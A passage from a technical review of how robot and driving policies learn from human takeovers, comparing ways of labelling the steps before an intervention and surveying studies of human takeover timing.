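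A wrong label here changes the speed at a place where the driver was happy with it. The driver can object on the next lap, so the error is easier to notice than one inside a neural network. But the system also learned from accidental interventions, and the drivers affected found it difficult and irritating to undo them. The averaging probably makes undoing them harder. If an accidental press raises the stored speed from 70 to 75, a lap of driving at 70 only brings it down to 72.5.

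### Negative rewards inside a window

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, so the most direct way to use a bad label is to make it a negative reward. Liu and colleagues did this for Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), one of the methods they compared with Sirius. IQL is an offline method, so it learns from a fixed log. It estimates how much future reward follows each action, then clones the logged actions, giving more weight to those that look better than usual for their state.

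IQL's rewards were 1 for completing the task, 0.25 for each takeover step, −0.25 for each window step and 0 for everything else. Liu and colleagues tuned these values, and IQL did worse with a reward for success alone. Even with the tuned rewards, IQL did clearly worse than Sirius on the same data. Liu and colleagues point out that the log contains only successes, because the person rescued every run, and that this makes it hard to learn which states are worth more than others.

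The rewards may also have been part of the problem. In the car example, a 15-step window subtracts 3.75 from the total reward and the 25-step takeover after it adds 6.25. Before discounting, a run with this takeover scores 2.5 more than a run without one, while completing the task adds only 1. The bonus for takeover steps is presumably meant to favour the person's actions, but it also rewards getting into trouble and being rescued. The poor result for IQL is therefore weak evidence against penalising the window, because the penalty was combined with a larger bonus.

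### RLIF penalises the takeover and lets the blame spread

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) doesn't use a window. It gives the learner's last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. It then trains on all the steps, including the person's, with an off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, which can learn from actions that other policies or people chose. The method doesn't require the person to act well after taking over. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, which would be a poor action to copy.

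Earlier steps get some of the blame through discounting. Reinforcement learning multiplies a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If the driver takes over at step 115, step 114 gets the −1. Ignoring anything after the takeover, the earlier steps have the following returns.

| Step | 15-step window | RLIF, γ = 0.99 | RLIF, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
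| 114 | Bad | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 100 | Bad | −0.87 | −0.23 |
| 99 | Not bad | −0.86 | −0.21 |
| 65 | Not bad | −0.61 | −0.01 |
| 0 | Not bad | −0.32 | 0.00 |

A fixed window labels steps 99 and 100 differently, although the car was doing nearly the same thing at both. RLIF has no such cutoff, but its discount factor γ acts much like the window length. When γ is 0.99, a large part of the penalty for a takeover reaches the start of the drive, and when γ is 0.9, most of it stays within about ten steps of the takeover.

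The more important difference is that RLIF learns from many runs together, while a fixed window labels each run separately. Suppose that cars in the position reached at step 65 need a takeover 50 steps later in one run out of ten, whatever action they take there. Every action then has a value of about −0.06, and because the policy depends only on how actions compare, this shared penalty doesn't change it. Takeovers affect what the policy learns only where one action leads to them more often than another. With enough data, RLIF can therefore identify step 100 as the start of the trouble.

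This doesn't protect RLIF from unnecessary takeovers. If a driver regularly takes over when the car drives straight at a narrow gap, but not when it slows down first, the learner will discover that slowing down avoids the penalty. In one sense the reward isn't wrong, since a takeover did occur and the objective is to have fewer of them, but the policy then adapts to the driver's nervousness as well as to the road. Luo and colleagues clearly state their assumption that the choice of when to take over correlates with how poor the learner's actions are. The reward can also favor doing nothing, because a robot that never moves gets a perfect score of zero unless the person also takes over when it stalls.

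On average, RLIF did two to three times as well as the best variant of DAgger on simulated control tasks, and the gap was wider when the experts were worse. However, the main simulated supervisor has no reaction delay, so the −1 nearly always lands on or right next to the bad action. This supervisor uses a reference value function to compare the learner's action with a better one, and takes over with a fixed probability, such as 0.95, if the difference is large enough. Luo and colleagues also trained a real robot with a human supervisor, which is a better test of how well the labelling rule works with ordinary human timing.

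### When a rescue makes the bad steps look good

Many systems that combine reinforcement learning with takeovers use only a reward for finishing the task. If such a system treats the steps before a takeover like any others, those steps get credit when the task is later completed. For example, if the car drifts at step 110, the driver rescues it and the car completes its task at step 200, then with γ = 0.99 the drift has a return of about 0.40. The driver earned that reward, but the learner's estimate of future reward cannot separate the driver's contribution from that of the drift.

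*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method meant to remove this credit. PACT uses a separate model of task progress to find a suspicious segment of the run, then lowers the value targets there. The correction grows exponentially towards the end of the segment, because the early steps may have been harmless exploration. With a steepness setting of 2, it rises from about 14% of its full size at the first step to 100% at the last. This is a compromise between a window and RLIF, because the blame starts at a definite step but is small there.

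If the learner assigns a higher value to the robot's action than to the person's at the moment of the takeover, the full correction equals the difference. Otherwise, there is no correction. A mistaken takeover can therefore do harm only when the learner was right to value the robot's action more highly.

PACT also trains the policy directly at the takeover state. One term pulls the policy's action towards the person's, and another pushes it away from the action the robot would have taken. Across five tasks on a real robot, PACT's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for the same kind of training without these changes.

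### Pushing a large model away from its last ten actions

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents HAPO, a method for fine-tuning these models on human takeovers. HAPO marks the K = 10 actions before each takeover as undesirable and all other actions, both the person's and the robot's, as desirable.

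HAPO adapts a technique for training chatbots called KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each output. Training compares the new policy π with a frozen copy from the start of the round, π_ref, using

r = log(π(a | o) / π_ref(a | o)),

where o is the robot's observation. If r is 0, the new policy is as likely to choose the action as the old one was. For a desirable action, training increases σ(r − z), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and z measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one overall. For an undesirable action, it increases σ(z − r), which pushes r down and makes the action less likely.

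The push to make an action marked bad less likely weakens as the action's probability falls. With z set to 0, the slope that drives the change is 0.25 when the probability is unchanged, about 0.08 when it has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and 0.01 when it has fallen to a hundredth. This limits the damage from a wrong label, but a tenfold drop in the probability of a good action is already a serious change.

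Two other choices increase the influence of the window. Each training batch consists of 50% expert actions, 25% takeover actions and 25% undesirable actions, so the window steps that made up 5% of the 10,000-sample log, and had no influence in Sirius, would fill a quarter of every batch. HAPO also gives an undesirable action more weight when the current policy's own output is close to it. That makes sense for real mistakes, since the policy is still making them. But the robot chose every action in the window itself, so at the start of training its output will usually also be close to the good actions that were marked bad, and those will get more weight too.

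Xia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, an openly available model, on four simulated manipulation tasks with 300 demonstrations, then collected 50 supervised runs per task. The mean success rates were as follows.

| Method | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Before learning from takeovers | 40.5% |
| DAgger-style cloning of all the data | 39.0% |
| Sirius-style weighting | 39.5% |
| DPO, with artificially perturbed actions as the bad examples | 37.0% |
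| TPO, which compares whole trajectories | 41.5% |
| KTO without the extra weighting | 44.5% |
| HAPO | 48.0% |

(The paper prints a mean of 43.5% for KTO, but its four task scores average 44.5%.)

Ignoring the window did not help here, and pushing away from it did. This seems to favour the riskier use of the labels, but the difference between 40.5% and 48% is only about 1.5 standard errors if each method had 200 trials. That count assumes 50 trials per task, which the scores suggest because they are all even percentages. The methods also differ in more than how they treat the window. HAPO, KTO, TPO and DPO all hold the new policy close to the old one. The two cloning methods do not, and Xia and colleagues attribute cloning's poor results to this.

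The DPO result comes closest to testing the labels, because DPO keeps the constraint but replaces the robot's real pre-takeover actions with noisy versions of its predictions. DPO did worst of all. This suggests that real mistakes are more useful than invented ones, though it might also mean that randomly perturbed actions make poor negative examples. A version of HAPO that gave the ten steps no weight and changed nothing else would be a cleaner comparison.

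HAPO also did better than DAgger-style cloning on a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick. The supervised data was 20 runs. HAPO raised success from 65% to 85% under the original conditions and from 25% to 55% when the stick's position varied, with 20 trials for each figure. DAgger-style cloning stayed at 65% in the first case and fell to 10% in the second. In simulation, HAPO also improved a second model, π0-FAST, from 68% to 76% on one task and from 64% to 74% on another.

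Xia and colleagues used 20 actions a second for their real-robot demonstrations, so a ten-action window lasts half a second. If the operator takes longer than that to react, the window holds only the end of the mistake, and the beginning counts as desirable. HAPO then encourages the actions that start the error and discourages only those that finish it. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead attach the negative label to actions that the robot predicted during the takeover but never carried out, so they don't label any past steps as bad.

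## What studies have measured about when people take over

Measuring the lag between a robot's error and a human takeover requires knowing when the error began, but nobody marks that moment while a robot is learning. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore trained a reference policy for each task and used it to score every step that people had supervised.

### Progress in the steps before a takeover

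Eight people who were familiar with operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned by reinforcement learning. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps.

Under the reference policy, Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s, and V\*(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s. Since the only reward comes from completing the task, V\* is roughly γ^d, where γ is the discount factor and d is the number of steps the reference policy still needs. With γ = 0.99, the value is about 0.61 at 50 steps from completion and 0.45 at 80 steps.

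The ratio between the Q\* values of the robot's action and the best available action was nearly identical at takeovers and at other steps. If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's action should have looked worse by this measure at takeovers. The change in V\* over several steps better separated takeovers from other steps, because takeovers tended to follow stretches in which V\* had levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant and every task.

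Part of the contrast arises because small losses add up. An action that wastes two steps lowers the value by only 2%, which barely changes the ratio, but nine such actions in a row lower the value by 17%. The result is still evidence against the idea that one visibly bad action usually triggers a takeover.

From this, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a rule for simulating a supervisor. The probability of a takeover at step t is

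- α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}) < δ;
- β otherwise.

They tried values of k from 1 to 32 and values of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose k = 9 and δ = −0.158. The negative threshold is surprising because a robot that stands still has a change of zero, which is above −0.158, so the rule does not count it as stalled. The rule flags a stall only if the value falls over nine steps by about as much as it would if the robot went from 50 steps short of completion to 80. So the fitted rule detects setbacks, perhaps a dropped object, more than the plateaus the paper emphasises.

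### How well the progress rule predicts takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the rule on data not used in the fitting. They compared it with a rule based on the value of the current action, and with random guesses made as often as people intervened. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that were real, and recall is the share of real interventions that the rule predicted. The random row implies that people intervened at 8.4% of steps, which gives the counts in the last two columns.

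| Rule | Precision | Recall | Correct alarms per 1,000 steps | False alarms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 51 | 239 |
| Action value | 0.114 | 0.449 | 38 | 293 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 7 | 77 |

The progress rule predicts interventions better than the alternatives, but more than four in five of its alarms are false and it misses about 40% of the real interventions. Teegavarapu and colleagues chose k and δ to maximise the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The progress rule scores 0.27, the action-value rule scores 0.18, and predicting an intervention at every step would score 0.15.

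The fitted probabilities, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377, are also hard to reconcile with the data. If they were the chances that a person intervened at each step, people would have intervened at more than a third of steps even when the robot was doing well.

The study's protocol may have produced some of the pattern. Participants were told to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, which is close to what the progress score measures. People told to prevent collisions might have responded to other signs.

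The reference policy is also an imperfect standard, because a task can have several good solutions. If the policy would grasp an object from the left and the person prefers the right, which steps count as progress will differ between them. The person's action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. A takeover is therefore weak evidence that the robot's action at that moment was worse than the person's.

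If a method labels steps before a takeover as bad, the finding favours labelling a stretch of steps over labelling only the last action. It doesn't show that the stretch should be nine steps long, because k is the period over which the rule compares progress, not a measured delay. The fit used a single k for all eight people and all three tasks, so the study didn't test whether one lag fits everyone.

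Four participants supervised the training of six learning methods on two tasks, and Teegavarapu and colleagues repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The supervisor based on the progress rule ranked the methods exactly as the human trials had. The action-value supervisor, which resembles the one in most of Luo and colleagues' simulations, made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people. The progress rule had a precision of only 17.5%, so matching the human ranking is weak evidence that a rule times individual takeovers correctly.

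### Novices act sooner than experienced operators

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) compared people directly. Their 27 participants were staff and doctoral students from Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Eleven were novices, eleven had intermediate experience and five were experienced. Each person watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

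The robot's behaviour was a recording, so everyone saw the same thing until they intervened. In each tunnel, the robot failed in a planned way, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Jiang and colleagues measured when people intervened relative to a point 10 seconds after the robot got stuck there.

An analysis of variance gave the following results. The last column is each source's share of the total variation, calculated from the paper's sums of squares.

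| Source of variation in timing | F | p | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 14.60 | < 0.001 | 30% |
| Expertise | 5.35 | 0.006 | 7% |
| Tunnel and expertise combined | 0.40 | 0.88 | 2% |
| Everything else | – | – | 62% |

Novices intervened earlier than intermediate operators (p = 0.002) and experienced ones (p = 0.003). Both of those groups generally waited until the robot had run into an obstacle. They also acted closer to the reference point, so the novices' average must have fallen before it.

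By the reference point, the robot had already been stuck for 10 seconds and had hesitated at earlier places, so an intervention before that point could still come after trouble had begun. Novices often explained that the robot had stopped, was close to a wall or was going back over ground it had already covered, so they saw themselves as reacting to an error. Experienced operators knew that the robot sometimes recovered from such hesitations and gave it time.

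The lag therefore depends partly on the operator's patience. One intermediate operator deliberately waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes worked out a solution in that time. A two-second window, the delay that Liu and colleagues estimate for Sirius, would cover only the end of that wait. For a novice who stepped in at the first hesitation, the same window might cover steps from which the robot would have recovered on its own.

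The third tunnel contains the clearest signs of unnecessary takeovers. Its planned failure was a wrong turn near the end of the mission, and only a few participants recognised and corrected it. The others must have intervened for some other reason, and the robot explored more when left alone. Across all four tunnels, novices' interventions did not significantly increase the area explored compared with no intervention (p = 0.13), although badly placed waypoints may explain this as much as bad timing does.

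The p-values make the evidence on expertise look stronger than it is. The analysis has 96 residual degrees of freedom, the number expected if all 108 interventions were treated as independent. Each person contributed four interventions, so someone who habitually steps in early counts four times. The experienced group was also very small.

The variation between tunnels is a more serious problem for a fixed window, and the unexplained variation is larger still. Among people with the same level of expertise watching the same tunnel, takeover times had a standard deviation of more than 100 seconds, if the analysis used seconds. Some of that variation comes from people reacting to different hesitations along the route, but a method that uses only the takeover cannot identify which hesitation prompted it.

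### Lags when the failure begins at a known time

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to measuring the lag between a failure and the takeover, because the experimenters chose when each failure began. Twenty people sat in a driving simulator with their hands loosely on the wheel while an automated car followed a bend. A few seconds into each trial, the steering developed a constant bias without warning, and the car began to drift. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

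The experiment varied how fast the car drifted. The fitted average lag is 0.64F − 0.33 seconds, where F is the number of seconds the car would take to leave the road without a takeover. The table uses this formula to give the lag for the four failures that every driver saw repeatedly. It also shows the labelling errors that the 15-step window from the earlier car example would cause at 10 steps a second.

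| Time until the car would leave the road (s) | Average lag (s) | Standard deviation for a typical driver (s) | Error with a 15-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4 steps wrongly blamed |
| 4.68 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 12 steps missed |
| 7.12 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 27 steps missed |
| 9.55 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 43 steps missed |

The drivers, the car and the road are the same in every row. A window that suits a sudden failure is therefore far too short for a slow drift, at least if the drift counts as bad from its first moment. Arguably, the first second of a slow drift is still acceptable driving. Treating it that way would shorten the lag but make the start of the error harder to define.

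Calibrating the window to each supervisor would help only to a limited extent, because most of the variation occurs within the same driver. For a failure of a given severity, about 61% of the predicted spread in lag came from variation within the same driver, about 35% from differences between drivers, and the rest from uncertainty in the estimates. Listening for spoken letters while supervising added about a tenth of a second to the lag and probably made it a little more variable.

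Drivers took over before the failure had begun in 2.5% of trials. Mole and colleagues excluded these, but in a robot's training log, every step before such a takeover would be acceptable. The rate could easily differ in other settings. Every trial contained a failure, which may have made drivers quicker to take over, but the empty road gave them few other reasons to do so.

The results also fit the finding about stalled progress. Drivers tolerated less drift when it built up slowly, and Mole and colleagues suggest that people may add up small errors over time until the total prompts them to act. In that case, no single step triggers the takeover, and the delay before it depends on how quickly the error adds up.

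### When the car asks the driver to take over

There are many more measurements of drivers responding to a request from the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that applies to all situations. In the largest collection it cites, takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each of those values is the mean of an experimental condition, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), so individual responses vary even more. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow responses.

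Traffic alone can change how quickly drivers take over. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of about one second in both cases. Road tests by four manufacturers produced averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

Takeover timing varied less in some experiments. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, 30 simulator drivers reacted in 3.12 seconds on average across 18 scenarios. Visibility, the gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration did not significantly affect reaction time. A single lag might be a tolerable approximation when the same kind of event keeps recurring, though the standard deviation here was still 0.62 seconds, or about six steps at 10 steps a second.

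These figures are a better guide to how much lags vary than to how long they last. The drivers were responding to a clear request, whereas the supervisor of a learning robot first has to notice that something is wrong.

### Takeovers on ordinary roads

Recordings of everyday driving show how often people take over for reasons unrelated to an error, though they don't establish when an error began. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. They analysed driver behaviour in 6,206 of these, excluding takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, and those in which the situation was unclear. Many of the excluded takeovers presumably happened because of the driver's plans, not a fault in the car's driving.

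The recorded time of the takeover was fairly accurate. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. That is less than one step at 10 steps a second, and much smaller than the variation in people's reaction times.

Wang and Zhou also tested whether drivers take over when the car brakes less than a person would. They measured looming, the closing speed divided by the distance to the car in front. Closing at 5 metres a second from 50 metres away gives a looming of 0.1 per second. They used a model of human braking to predict what the looming would have been if a typical driver had controlled the last second, then subtracted this from the real value to get the excess.

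Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second. As in the Q-OIL study, a comparison over a short stretch of behaviour gives some information about when people act. But adding excess looming to a model that already included speed and current looming improved it only slightly. The chance that the model ranked a moment just before a takeover above some other moment rose from 75.6% to 76.5%.

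Research on Tesla's Autopilot suggests that it can be normal for drivers to anticipate trouble. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the news site Slashdot, counts 8,682 "tricky situations", of which drivers anticipated 90.6% and responded to 4.5% quickly or in good time. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a forum post that quotes the study's abstract, gives the count as 8,729, out of 18,928 Autopilot disengagements. By either count, fewer than half of the disengagements involved a tricky situation.

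Supervisors of learning robots probably take over in anticipation of trouble much less often than drivers do. If they did so as often, a fixed window would mostly mark acceptable steps as bad. A driver can routinely switch off the assistance well before a difficult junction, while the operators in the tunnel study mostly waited for visible trouble, and the participants in the Q-OIL study were there to let the robot learn.

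## How the length of the window is chosen

The lag between an error and a takeover varies with the person and the failure, but a fixed window needs one length. Sirius and EIL both use 15 steps, Sirius because of how fast a person reacts and EIL because of how far ahead a car plans.

### Two routes to 15 steps

The window in Sirius should reach back to the moment when the robot started to go wrong. Liu and colleagues observed that their operator took 2 seconds on average to react to unwanted behaviour, long enough for about 15 robot actions. That implies 7.5 actions a second and a simple rule:

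window length = reaction time × steps per second.

The paper gives the average reaction time but not its spread. Its list of settings that differ between tasks includes the image size and the number of demonstrations but not the window length, so all four tasks presumably used 15 steps.

For EIL, Spencer and colleagues accept that the best length depends on both the person's reaction time and the planner, but they consider the planner more important in their experiments. Each planned path is 15 steps (about 3 metres) long. They reason that by the time the car reaches a bad state, its planned paths have usually been leading there for 15 steps, which is much longer than a person usually takes to react.

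This makes more sense given that EIL's cost function scores a whole path, so a bad label on a step marks the whole plan made there as bad. A plan to drive straight for 3 metres into a wall is bad even if the first 20 centimetres are harmless, and the car drives only those 20 centimetres before it plans again.

However, the argument supports a 15-step window only if the driver takes over when the car reaches the trouble, and drivers try to take over before a crash. Suppose the car would hit a wall at step 120 and the driver takes over at step 115. The planned paths can reach the wall only from step 105 onwards, so the planner's horizon justifies labelling only the last 10 steps before the takeover as bad. A 15-step window would also include steps 100 to 104, when every path the car considered ended before the wall.

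Liu and colleagues cite the 2020 EIL paper as evidence that people respond with a delay. In the 2021 version, Spencer and colleagues treat that delay as the less important consideration.

### When the robot or the person changes

For a robot that makes 7.5 decisions a second, plans 15 steps (3 metres) ahead, and has a supervisor who reacts in 2 seconds, both rules give a window of 15 steps. This agreement is a coincidence, and most changes to the system would make the rules give different lengths.

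| Change | Window from reaction time | Window from planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Twice as many decisions a second, planner still looks 15 steps ahead | 30 | 15 |
| Twice as many decisions a second, planner still looks 3 metres ahead | 30 | 30 |
| Twice the speed, planner still looks 3 metres ahead | 15 | 7 or 8 |
| Planner looks 30 steps ahead | 15 | 30 |
| Supervisor reacts in 1 second | 7 or 8 | 15 |

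The row for speed makes the reaction-time rule look better than it is, because people tend to notice a fast drift sooner than a slow one. Sirius has no planner, only a recurrent network that outputs one action at a time, so the planner rule could not be used to set its window length.

Copying a number of steps from one system to another is also risky, because the length of a step varies. Fifteen steps last 2 seconds in Sirius and roughly 3 seconds on the EIL car. They would last 0.75 seconds in HAPO's real-robot demonstrations, which run at 20 actions a second, and 3.75 seconds in a driving simulator that records 4 frames a second. HAPO's window lasts half a second, a quarter of the reaction time that Liu and colleagues observed.

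### Policies that commit to several actions

Many recent policies predict a chunk of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before taking another observation. *Surgical WAM* (2026) defines the execution horizon as the number of actions the robot carries out before it replans. A longer execution horizon saves computation but leaves the robot with less feedback. The EIL car plans 15 steps ahead but has an execution horizon of 1.

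Suppose a robot commits to 30 actions at a time. It makes a new decision at step 90, and a human takes over at step 115. A 15-step window marks steps 100 to 114 as bad, but the robot chose those actions at step 90, along with the ten before them. If an obstacle appeared at step 95, the decision may have been reasonable given what the robot could see at step 90. It would then make more sense to count the window in decisions, and to ask whether the robot should have looked again sooner.

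Chunks also change how much data a window affects. If each training example is an observation with the 30 actions that follow it, every example that starts between steps 71 and 114 contains at least one action from the 15-step window. A method can drop all 44 of these examples, or it can drop only the 15 that start inside the window and still train the robot on some of the actions marked bad through the other 29. The same ℓ can therefore be much too long or ineffective, depending on how the training code handles chunks.

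### A simple model of the best length

Neither rule accounts for whether it is worse to label a good step as bad or to miss a bad one. A simple model can, though it is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of these papers.

Let L be the lag of a randomly chosen takeover, and assume that it is always positive. Each wrongly blamed step costs b and each missed step costs g. A window of ℓ steps then has an expected cost of

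C(ℓ) = b · E[max(ℓ − L, 0)] + g · E[max(L − ℓ, 0)].

Now lengthen the window by one step. If L is at most ℓ, the extra step was acceptable, and blaming it adds b. If L is greater than ℓ, the extra step was a bad one that the shorter window missed, so including it saves g. Writing F(ℓ) for the probability that L is at most ℓ, the expected change is

C(ℓ + 1) − C(ℓ) = b · F(ℓ) − g · (1 − F(ℓ)).

This is negative when F(ℓ) is below g/(g + b). The best window is therefore the shortest one for which F(ℓ) reaches g/(g + b), which is the g/(g + b) quantile of the lag. The same calculation solves the newsvendor problem, in which a shop decides how many newspapers to stock.

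Suppose lags of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps are equally likely. The table gives the average number of labelling errors per takeover and the resulting weighted total, where the less serious kind of error has a weight of 1.

| Window | Wrongly blamed | Missed | Cost if b = g | Cost if b = 3g | Cost if g = 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 7 | **9** | 19 |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | **6** | 12 | 12 |
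| 20 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 19 | **9** |
| 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The best window is the median lag, 15 steps, when a wrongly blamed step and a missed step count equally. It falls to 10 steps, the 0.25 quantile, if a wrongly blamed step counts three times as much, and rises to 20 steps if a missed step does.

The best window length depends on what the learner does with the labels. Sirius only ignores the steps in the window, so labelling a good step as bad does little harm, and a window longer than the median lag makes sense. HAPO penalizes those steps, so the same mistake does more harm, which favours a shorter window.

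Under the model, the average reaction time may also be a poor choice of window length. Lags of 8, 10, 12, 15 and 30 steps have a mean of 15 but a median of 12, and the best window is 12 steps if labelling a step too many is as bad as labelling a step too few. The 30-step lag pulls the mean up, and measured takeover times often have a similar long tail of slow responses.

Even the best window mislabels many steps. If both kinds of error count equally, the best window in the table is 15 steps long, and it mislabels an average of 6 steps per takeover. The average takeover follows only 15 bad steps.

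The assumptions are strong. Every step from the error onset to the takeover has to be bad, and every earlier step acceptable. A wrong label has to do the same harm wherever it falls, although wrong labels that pile up in one place probably do more harm than the same number scattered. Including takeovers that anticipate an error would shorten the best window. The distribution of lags also has to stay the same throughout training, but Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, expect people to wait longer as the robot improves, because they trust it more to recover from small mistakes.

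The harms from mislabelling, b and g, are the hardest values to measure. Someone would have to mislabel steps on purpose and see how much worse the trained robot became.

### Does a badly chosen window do much harm?

Sirius provides little evidence on how long the window should be, because Liu and colleagues in effect compared only a window of 15 steps with no window. The 15-step window did better, but a window of 8 or 25 steps might have done better than that.

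Spencer and colleagues claim that badly chosen values of αL and αE "smoothly degrade performance to be similar to HG-DAgger", but their experiments don't test this. If they are right, the choice of length would be fairly safe, because the worst outcome would be to lose the benefit of the labels. In their experiments, they instead varied how bad the learner's action had to be before a simulated expert took over. Of the five thresholds they tried, an intermediate one gave the lowest error after 200 steps.

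That experiment is somewhat relevant to the choice of window length. When the expert takes over earlier, more of the last 15 steps before the takeover are acceptable driving. But an earlier takeover also changes how many corrections the learner receives and which states it reaches, so we can't tell from the result how much the labels contributed.

The claim has some mathematical support at the extremes. The cost function on the EIL car includes a constant term, which raises or lowers the cost of every path equally. With a window of zero (and αE at 0), every learner step counts as good enough. Training can then lower the constant until all of these steps have costs below the threshold, which removes the bounds loss. The constant doesn't affect the copying loss, which depends only on differences between costs, so the method reduces to HG-DAgger. If every learner step counts as bad, training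 can raise the constant instead, with the same result.

Between these extremes, some steps are good enough and others are bad, so shifting the constant can't generally satisfy all the labels, and training has to change how the paths rank. If the labels are wrong, the new ranking can make the learner worse than HG-DAgger, and the losses don't prevent this.

### What happened with windows of 5 and 30 steps

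Zhu and colleagues compare window lengths more directly. A person supervised a learner on three simulated driving tasks, and a simulated expert supervised a humanoid robot that was too difficult for a person to control. Many of the takeovers came late because the experimenters asked for more tolerance of errors as training went on. Others came late because the person didn't react in time or waited to see whether the car would recover.

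The EIL paper reports trying windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad performed poorly, and so did treating every step outside the window as good. The paper concludes that the 30 steps contain both good and bad behaviour, so a method shouldn't penalise them all equally. It doesn't give scores for these attempts, so it's impossible to tell how quickly performance fell as the window grew.

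They settled on a version of EIL that counts a step as good only if it lies outside the 30-step window. It apparently still marks the last 5 steps as bad and leaves the 25 before them unlabelled, though the description is not entirely clear. In the five-lag example above, marking the last 5 steps as bad and leaving the 20 before them unlabelled would produce no wrong labels. The 20 unused steps per takeover would be a modest loss when most of the log consists of robot steps.

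The compromise still performed worse than HG-DAgger on two of the four tasks. "Crashes" in the table includes runs that ended because the car left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Measure | EIL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Distance (simulator units) | 130 | 510 |
| Highway | Crashes | 100% | 85% |
| Roundabout | Task completed | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Roundabout | Crashes | 29.9% | 36.2% |
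| Intersection | Task completed | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Intersection | Crashes | 43.8% | 44.9% |
| Humanoid | Reward | 2,433 | 3,344 |

The differences on the roundabout and at the intersection are about one standard deviation or less. On the highway, HG-DAgger drove almost four times as far as EIL, a gap of about eight standard deviations. This is fairly strong evidence that a poor choice of labels can make EIL perform worse than HG-DAgger.

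This comparison did not test the original EIL, though. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy to copy the expert and keep the learned cost low, whereas the original directly picks the path with the lowest cost. They were also comparing EIL with their own method, under long delays that EIL was not designed for. A careful adaptation of EIL might have done better.

The highway car trained with EIL was the fastest and crashed on every run. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the good labels, because when a takeover comes late, some bad driving before it is labelled good, which makes the cost function too optimistic. If they are right, labelling bad steps good did more harm than labelling good steps bad, and a highway supervisor who reacts late would need a longer window or fewer good labels.

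Even a window that exactly matches the expert's delay can't undo all the effects of a long delay. On the humanoid task, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of expert data with different delays. Its reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. HG-DAgger doesn't label the steps before a takeover, so wrong labels can't explain the decline. If an expert waits until a car is about to hit a tree, the recording shows how to avoid the tree but may show nothing about how to stay on the road.

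### Moving the takeover instead of the window

Another way to test whether the window matches the lag is to keep the label fixed and delay the takeover. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, using simulated supervisors who pressed an emergency stop a fixed number of steps after the robot's behaviour became bad enough. Only the final step received the penalty of −1.

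RLIF, which learns from this penalty alone, got worse under the delay, so discounting evidently didn't pass enough of the penalty back to the start of the error. Using a single penalty instead of a window means RLIF doesn't require choosing a window length, but it is still sensitive to the lag.

Pronovost and colleagues found that their own method, RIFT, still performed well. RIFT uses the same penalty and adds another for departing from the learner's starting policy, which usually comes from behavioural cloning. This suggests that the harm from a badly placed label depends on what else guides the learner. If the starting policy can already do most of the task, misplaced labels have less effect on the learner's behaviour. The evidence comes entirely from simulated supervisors with a constant delay, which is easier to learn from than the variable delays of real people.

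### Correcting the steps before the takeover

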